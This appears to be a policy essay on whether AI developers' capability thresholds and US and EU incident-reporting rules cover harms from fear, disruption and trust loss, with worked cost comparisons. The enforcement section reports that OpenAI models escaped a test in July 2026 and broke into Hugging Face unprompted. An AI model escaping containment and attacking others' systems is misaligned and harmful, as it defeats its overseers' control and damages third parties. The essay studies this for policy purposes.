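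The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make important decisions. It gives particular attention to manipulation over several exchanges with a model but, unlike Google DeepMind's capability level, does not require more than one. A forged water warning sent to a million residents could therefore count, though a prank might not if "strategic" implies a larger purpose than getting attention.

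Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from false content. These examples cover disruption, distress and some causes of trust loss much more directly than the American laws do. However, the Code sets no limit on harms such as mass anxiety. Developers decide which of these other risks their models pose, and they write and justify their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

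### Incidents that developers must report in Europe

Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Act recognises four outcomes that make an incident serious: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets these deadlines for an initial report:

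| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer must therefore report a disruption of infrastructure eight days sooner than a death. The Commission may have set the shorter deadline because a failure that is still spreading can need a faster response than a death that has already happened, not because it considers a blackout worse. The period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved, so a company that learns of its role a month after a disruption still has the full two days.

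The two-day deadline may rarely apply, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. On a literal reading, no outage that ends is irreversible, including the one in Spain and Portugal, where engineers restored the grids by the next morning. A more lenient reading is possible, because the Code elsewhere describes systemic risks that are hard to reverse as including changes that take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair. An attack that destroyed transformers with a year-long waiting list for replacements would meet that description, although power might return much sooner.

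Official guidance helps only a little. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says its test for infrastructure has two parts, and that a disruption is "serious" if, for example, it creates an imminent threat. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, not to general-purpose models. The EU has since delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amending law to 27 July 2026, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for one main group of systems.

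The Code is clearer about psychological harm because it expressly includes serious harm to mental health, even if only one person is affected. A night of fear would probably not qualify, but a severe case of PTSD could if the developer had reason to think its model contributed. Repeated small attacks also count more easily than in America, since each needs only one qualifying outcome and a developer may combine similar incidents in one report.

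### The first year of enforcement

In the first incidents to test these laws, models attacked other companies' systems without being told to, so the incidents concerned loss of control more than misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required a report, since nobody was hurt, the financial harm was limited and it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, conclude that no such escape had clearly met the states' definition.

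European officials were more active. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office was also investigating Anthropic and that lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reaches. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI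 Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act arguably did not require a report, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, or seriously harm property or fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. An attack that shut down a hospital or a power grid would be more clearly reportable, but none of these cases settles what "irreversible"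 means.

### One outage under three laws

Suppose criminals use an advanced AI model to attack a power company, and a city of a million people loses electricity for three days. Nobody dies or is physically injured. Businesses lose $600 million in trade, the power company's equipment survives, and most residents are frightened. On 4 May the developer learns that its model was involved.

If the city is in California, the developer has nothing to report, whether or not the criminals supervised the model. The casualty count is zero, and $600 million is below $1 billion even if lost trade counts as property. The developer's other duties continue, because its framework has to address what could happen as well as what did. At $200 million a day, losses would pass $1 billion on the sixth day. Those losses would make a longer attack a catastrophic risk, but only if lost trade counts as property and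 nobody supervised the model.

The results will be the same under New York's law once it takes effect. Its 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't affect events that developers don't have to report.

If this attack happened in an EU city, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report it, and would already have had to assess the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The disruption is serious but probably not irreversible, so the two-day deadline would not apply. The attack is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report would be due by 9 May. A developer that had not signed would have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it could argue that the act's definition of a serious incident does not cover this kind of breach.

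| Feature of the outage | California and New York | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths or physical injuries | below the bar of more than 50 people | no report on this ground |
| $600 million of lost trade | below $1 billion, and may not be property damage | no minimum, but may not be harm to property |
| Three days without power | no separate test | 2 days to report, only if irreversible |
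| Cyberattack | counts only if unsupervised and above the bar | 5 days to report |
| Widespread fear | not counted | 15 days to report, only if it seriously harms someone's health |
| Report required | no | yes, within 5 days |

In Europe, the developer has to report because of the break-in, not because a million people lost power or were afraid. If the criminals had instead used the model to send forged blackout warnings, and the power had stayed on, there would be no break-in to report. The developer would still have had to assess harmful manipulation in advance, but it would have to report the hoax only if someone suffered serious harm to health or property, or if the hoax led to a breach of fundamental-rights law.

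## Do capability thresholds neglect these harms?

A hoax that no law requires a developer to report may still be a harm that AI companies should plan for. The case for changing their capability thresholds has four premises:

1. Misuse of AI can do severe harm through fear, disruption or trust loss while killing and injuring few people.
2. AI makes such misuse notably more likely, or its effects notably larger.
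3. Companies' capability thresholds do not respond to this kind of harm.
4. Nothing else protects people from it well enough.

If all four are true, companies have a reason to change the thresholds.

Two published criticisms come close to this argument. In Breaking Defense, Brobst compares the AI industry to someone who watches the sky for asteroids and falls into a manhole. He thinks companies have hired staff and funded research to stop weapons of mass destruction but done relatively little about guns and bombs, which kill thousands of people every year. He fears that AI advice could make an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. In their TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Hersman and Nelson object that safety work centres on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. They argue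 that tests for that threat are a poor guide to chemical weapons, explosives and germs that don't spread from person to person, because they involve different technical steps.

These critics write mainly about attacks that kill. Brobst measures the danger in deaths, and 168 deaths is far above the bar of 50 in OpenAI's newer framework. He objects that companies pick threats by type of weapon and give too little weight to probability. He mentions fear only in his last lines, warning that it could spread far beyond the physical damage. Hersman and Nelson say the "lesser" attacks could cause chaos across countries, but they don't estimate how much. Both articles support premise 3 for ordinary bombs, because none of the three companies' capability thresholds covers those. They offer little evidence about hoaxes, outages or trust.

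### Whether mistaken fear counts

Some of the fear that follows an attack comes from misjudging the odds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and too little on how likely it is. In one experiment, people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from their drinking water when the risk was ten times larger. In the summer of 2001, American news outlets mentioned shark attacks 940 times in a month, although no reliable evidence showed that attacks had increased. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) adds that terrorists seem to understand this habit and can produce fear much greater than the expected harm.

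In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), the political scientist John Mueller argues that most of the cost of terrorism comes from the reaction to it. He expected the response to the anthrax letters to cost the US Postal Service alone about $5 billion, or $1 billion for each person the letters killed. He also cites an estimate that an extra half-hour in airports costs the American economy $15 billion a year. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), he adds that alarmism can help create the damage that terrorists want but cannot do by themselves.

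This is a criticism of governments and the public, but it supports premise 1. A threat model predicts what will follow from an attack, whoever is to blame. If officials will foreseeably spend billions of dollars after five deaths, those billions belong in the estimate, even if spending less would be wiser. Mueller himself says that with radiological and chemical weapons the potential for fear should be "a primary concern, not an ancillary one". He disagrees mainly about the remedy, and would look for the cheapest ways to reduce fear before paying for expensive ways to reduce a small danger.

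Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), are less sympathetic to counting fear. Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after 2001, while 431 people drowned in bathtubs there in 2011. Mueller and Stewart reject critics' objection that bathtubs don't frighten a nation, and would rather spend limited money on hazards that do more damage. But a ranking by deaths doesn't measure the damage done by fear. In an analysis for the Cato Institute, they find a mass anxiety about terrorism, "or at least a sense of concern", that had shown little sign of fading since 2001.

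Whether such a faint, lasting worry is a severe harm depends on a very small number. Suppose 50 million people have a worry with a weight of 0.001, a fiftieth of the weight used earlier for a day of fear. Over a year, the loss is:

50,000,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 18.25 million days

At 14,600 days per death, that equals 1,250 deaths. Many people will find this absurd, since someone who tells a pollster that terrorism worries her may not think about it again that week. An assessor who agrees should leave out very faint worry. Premise 1 then depends on stronger fear and on disruption. The evidence for the premise is good for long outages that affect millions of people, but poor for a scare that lasts one night in one town.

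Another objection is that counting fear as a harm rewards attackers. A company or government that ranks a scare as a severe harm shows terrorists that scares work. Mueller argues that people can defeat terrorists simply by refusing to be terrified. He quotes a 2004 message in which Osama bin Laden boasted that two fighters with an al-Qaeda banner were enough to make American generals come running.

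Sunstein replies that mistaken fear still hurts people. He imagines people who fear the arsenic in their water, although the amount is far too small to matter. They suffer from the fear itself and may also give up things they value because of it. A man who knows that his fear of flying is irrational may still be right to stay at home, because the flight would be dreadful for him. Sunstein concludes that governments should try information first and, if that fails, take cheap steps to reduce even baseless fear. He doesn't think that every unpleasant feeling deserves this treatment. For example, he would not count the loss that some people feel when the law stops them from discriminating by race, because that feeling is vicious in a way that fear of poisoned water isn't.

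The objection also confuses counting fear as a harm with giving in to it. If a company counts fear and therefore stops its model from forging emergency warnings, attackers get less of what they want. Publicity is a more serious worry. Sunstein warns that regulating a harmless thing can make people more afraid of it, and a public list of the most frightening hoaxes might inspire someone to try one. A company can avoid this by keeping its estimates confidential, as the American government did with its distress scores for dirty bombs.

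### Hoaxes were already cheap

People could easily frighten one another long before AI. In 2001, one man posted more than 500 letters containing harmless powder, and in 2013, one news agency's Twitter account was enough to spread a false report of an explosion at the White House. A model gives no uplift to a hoax that would have happened anyway. For example, if a prankster can already make one convincing picture of a broken bridge, and one picture is enough to stop the trains, a model that makes ten thousand pictures doesn't lengthen the delay.

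Brobst answers the same objection about weapons by arguing that easier access to information raises the chance that someone will use it, even if it was already public. Incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail, and a chatbot can help with both. His argument is less persuasive for hoaxes, which need little competence or logistics.

The argument is more persuasive for outages. The criminal with limited skills who extorted money from 17 organisations in a month used an AI agent, and it is hard to see how he could have done it without one. Hoax campaigns fall somewhere in between. A person working alone in 2001 could not have written thousands of different warnings, each in the right language and with the right street names, or imitated the voice of a particular town's mayor. AI has made this much easier. However, the recorded AI hoaxes have caused only small disruptions,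 so the evidence that making hoaxes easier to produce leads to much more harm is still weak.

A capability threshold governs what a company does with its next model, so premise 2 has to be true of new models. If people can already download a model that forges bridges well enough, strict safeguards on the next model won't reduce the number of forged bridges. With hacking, however, Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical for cybersecurity, so a new model can still enable attacks that older ones could not carry out. Premise 2 therefore gives companies a much better reason to change their thresholds for disruption than to add one for simple hoaxes.

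### The price of a casualty

Premise 3 is too simple as it stands, because the thresholds do respond to some disruption. Companies test hacking ability whatever the attacker's purpose, and the severity bars behind the thresholds count money as well as casualties. How much disruption the monetary half captures depends on how many dollars it treats as equal to one casualty. Dividing the sum of money in a bar by its number of casualties gives this rate:

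| Bar | Casualties | Money | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million per death |
| California, and New York as amended | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
| New York before the amendment | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million per casualty |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million per casualty |

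The US Department of Transportation values a death at $13.7 million, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to $685 million. An event that causes only financial damage therefore has to be about one and a half times as bad as one that causes only deaths to reach the harm threshold in OpenAI's newer framework.

The gap is wider in the *Preparedness Framework*. At $13.7 million per death, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $27.4 billion, so a monetary threshold of $200 billion is about seven times as high as the threshold for deaths. The exact ratio depends on how one reads OpenAI's phrases "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. 9,000 deaths and $200 billion imply $22 million per death, while 2,000 deaths and $900 billion imply $450 million. All of these readings give a value above $13.7 million per death.

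The difference is also large for injuries. If a serious injury is valued at a tenth of a death, 50 of them are worth $68.5 million. California's monetary threshold is nearly 15 times that amount, so on this valuation the law does not treat lost services and injuries equally.

Correcting the rates would change little, though. If OpenAI lowered the monetary part of its newer threshold to $685 million, the hypothetical attack on the emergency telephone number, with costs of $400 million and six deaths, would still not meet the threshold. If it lowered the monetary part of its older threshold to $27.4 billion, that threshold would still exclude the CrowdStrike failure, the Iberian blackout and the dirty bomb in Los Angeles, mainly because both of its parts are so high.

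None of the four bars includes a rate for fear or loss of trust. At the earlier estimate of $47 for a day of fear, it would take about 21 million person-days of fear to reach $1 billion. So premise 3 is true of fear and loss of trust, but only partly true of disruption.

### Monitoring, police and backup systems

OpenAI responds to premise 4 that usage rules and monitoring suit persuasion better than a threshold does. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought this reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected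 that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian countries.

Monitoring can't reach people who run a model at home, and OpenAI's thresholds don't bind them either, so they aren't a reason to prefer a threshold. A better reason is that a company monitoring its users may notice a hoaxer only after his first message has emptied a railway station, whereas a safeguard built before release could stop the message. But a company can build such a safeguard without a threshold. OpenAI announced its limits on violent content in October 2026 without adding a capability threshold for violence.

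Shanghai police announced an arrest only two days after the false video of the metro ceiling appeared. Quick arrests may discourage local pranksters, but they won't do much about a hoaxer in another country. Brobst wants companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to find suspicious accounts, even when their conversations break no rules. That might expose a plot early, but it would also subject many innocent people to scrutiny. Brobst himself lists compulsory surveillance among the harmful regulations that a major attack might provoke.

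Some people would rather make the public harder to frighten. Mueller cites evidence that people usually respond to disasters with "resourcefulness, civility, and mutual aid", and he thinks a large country can absorb even a terrible attack. Sunstein is less confident that officials can calm people. In 2002 he knew of no proven way to do it, and suspected that changing the subject might work best. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste, residents became more upset when officials tried to reassure them with figures.

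Making services resilient is easier than changing how people feel. A camera on a bridge or paper forms in a hospital will work even if everyone is frightened. Such backups also help after accidents like the CrowdStrike failure, so they may be a better use of money than another rule about AI. But a small town's water company may not have the money or staff for them. Premise 4 is more convincing for services like that than for a rail network that can check a bridge within minutes.

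### Fifty small attacks or one catastrophe

Even if all four premises were true, a company might have good reasons to set a high threshold. One is focus, since a team that spends half its time on hoaxes has less time for pandemics. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The other reason is that a few extreme events may do most of the harm, in which case preventing one of them could be worth more than preventing every small attack.

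The following comparison uses invented numbers, apart from the $13.7 million for a death and the $47 for a day of fear. Suppose AI leads to 50 additional small attacks a year. Each costs $10 million in lost services and frightens 200,000 people for one day, which adds $9.4 million. AI also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people. The expected losses per year are:

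small attacks: 50 × ($10 million + $9.4 million) = $970 million

catastrophe: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $13.7 million = $1.37 billion

The catastrophe comes out ahead, but not by much. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Small attacks | Catastrophe | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $970 million | $1.37 billion | catastrophe |
| Fear counts for nothing | $500 million | $1.37 billion | catastrophe |
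| A day of fear is twice as bad | $1.44 billion | $1.37 billion | small attacks |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 | $970 million | $137 million | small attacks |
| The catastrophe kills 15 million | $970 million | $20.6 billion | catastrophe |

The order reverses when the yearly chance of catastrophe falls below about 1 in 14,000. The chance of catastrophe is the assumption that matters most, because reasonable people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred, while they might disagree about how bad a day of fear is by a factor of two or five.

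Past experience can't establish the probability of a very rare event. Mueller and Stewart recall that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorist or other means, at 20 per cent a year. None happened in the next eleven years. If Garwin had been right, the chance of that would have been about 9 per cent, so his estimate was probably too high. But the chance would have been 90 per cent if the true figure was 1 per cent a year, and 99.9 per cent if it was 1 in 10,000. Those results are too close for an assessor to choose between the two lower figures based on eleven years without an explosion.

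Mueller and Stewart deny that rare extremes make ordinary analysis impossible. They point out that tornado deaths also vary, by up to twenty times from one year to the next, and that this doesn't prevent sensible analysis. But tornadoes strike every year, which gives analysts a long record to work from, and there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. Sunstein accepts that when people can't assign probabilities at all, they may do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That would favour a high threshold. But it doesn't justify ignoring probabilities that analysts could roughly estimate, which is essentially what Brobst accuses AI companies of doing.

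A company also has to ask how much of each loss its safeguards could prevent. Suppose they would prevent half of the expected loss from the catastrophe, because few models can help with it, but only 5 per cent of the loss from small attacks, because hoaxers can use other models. The safeguards would then prevent $685 million a year in expected losses from the catastrophe and $48.5 million from small attacks. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 100,000, the first figure would fall to $68.5 million, which is still more than the second. On these numbers, a company should use its most expensive safeguards against the worst attacks, even if small attacks do more harm in total. It should still take precautions against small attacks if they cost less than the harm they prevent.

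The 5 per cent figure is a guess about hoaxes. If most of the small attacks were intrusions that only the newest models could carry out, safeguards might prevent half of that loss too, and the company would again have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

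Assuming companies and governments took no new measures, the experts expected similar average harm from weapons and cyberattacks as from false or misleading information, but more extreme outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks. They gave weapons and cyberattacks an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 3.44 and 12.8 per cent for false or misleading information. The uncertainty is large, with 95 per cent intervals for the chance of catastrophe of 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 9 to 18 per cent for false or misleading information.

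"False information" in this study means errors that AI spreads inadvertently, so its score is little evidence about misuse. Deliberate disinformation belongs to another category, which also includes mass surveillance and censorship. That category wasn't among the five most severe risks, but when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1 per cent chose it, behind only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the concentration of power (23.5 per cent). The loss of a shared sense of reality, which is close to trust loss, was chosen by 21.6 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent.

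Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons why the list of concerns differs from the severity ranking. Risks outside an expert's field may be more vivid, or the severity scale may miss something that experts care about. The second explanation would support critics of today's capability thresholds. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy, but has no category for distress.

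The levels also match only roughly across columns, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths in one column and a continental or global collapse of infrastructure in another, with several countries losing power as the example. The Iberian blackout fits that example, so the wording allows a "catastrophic" rating, though an expert would probably have rated it lower because it was over by the next morning.

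In the financial column, "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Equating that with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, less than a hundredth of the Department of Transportation's figure. This scale therefore gives money far too much weight relative to deaths, whereas OpenAI's older bar gives it too little. Some experts may have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

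The answers can still help compare small attacks with a catastrophe. A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year. If the catastrophe did only the minimum $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $4.6 billion a year, almost five times the invented figure for small attacks. But the experts had studied AI risks and had no proven record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. If the chance were a fifth of the experts' estimate, the two expected losses would be roughly equal.

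### Four ways to change the rules

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer distinguish low risk from medium and would only assess whether a model reached High or Critical. The blogger thezvi regretted this because the four levels had let people place a model on a scale and ask how dangerous the middle of the scale was. He conceded that the lower levels may not have changed any decisions, since every decent new model would reach at least Medium. A new tier below High would need to trigger some action, such as an extra test or closer monitoring of certain requests.

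Hersman and Nelson give a reason for such a tier that doesn't depend on premise 1. They argue that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo, pursued both chemical and biological weapons. Mueller writes that it reportedly tried to spread germs at least nine times without killing anyone or even being noticed. One sect is weak evidence of a general pattern, but a company that cares only about catastrophes could still learn something by watching for smaller plots. Brobst would go further and give conventional weapons about the same importance as weapons of mass destruction. He proposes specialist staff and stronger safeguards on requests about conventional weapons, measures that would do more about bombings than about hoaxes.

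**A limit for disruption.** Companies or legislators could add a third part to the severity bar, so that an event counts if it causes enough disruption, whatever it costs and however few people it kills. The Iberian blackout gives a rough idea of the right number. It left nearly 60 million people without power for about eight hours, or 20 million person-days. At the British value of lost load, that was worth about $4.5 billion, or $225 per person-day. Fifty deaths are worth $685 million, so the equivalent limit is:

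$685 million ÷ $225 ≈ 3 million person-days

A city of a million people that lost power for three days would just reach this limit, and the 2015 power cut in Ukraine would fall far below it. The price comes from one country and one service, and a day without ambulances is surely worse than a day without electric light, so regulators would need a different limit for each service. The main advantage is that operators already record how many customers lose a service and for how long, so people could check whether an event counted. The change would affect laws most, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have thresholds for the hacking abilities involved. It would not count the fear of people who never lost a service.

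An assessor could score every threat model separately for casualties, money, disruption, distress and trust loss, as several governments do in their own assessments. The scores wouldn't trigger anything by themselves, but a company would have to write down, for example, that a forged evacuation order might frighten two million people, and explain why it had decided not to act. This approach suits distress and trust loss because nobody yet knows enough to set a limit for them. It also takes little effort, although a busy team can easily leave a box blank, as DHS did with distress.

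Arnold and Llerena have argued for a lower bar for reporting incidents, since a report takes little work. It would also produce evidence on premise 2, which is the least certain of the four premises for hoaxes. Suppose 40 hoaxes a year interrupt an essential service. Chance alone would usually move that number by about six, so a rise to 60 would stand out within a year or two. The reports could show that AI was responsible only if each one recorded whether the hoaxer used a model and whether an older or freely available model would have worked as well.

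AI companies can see what their users ask for, while police and railway managers see what happens afterwards. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships for governments and companies to pool such knowledge, including classified intelligence. Sunstein raises the risk that public warnings could alarm people without telling them anything useful, and confidential reports would also reduce that risk. But if the reports stayed secret, outsiders could not check whether the companies' thresholds had missed anything. A regulator could publish yearly totals, with the number of people affected and the length of each interruption, and keep the details of each hoax private.
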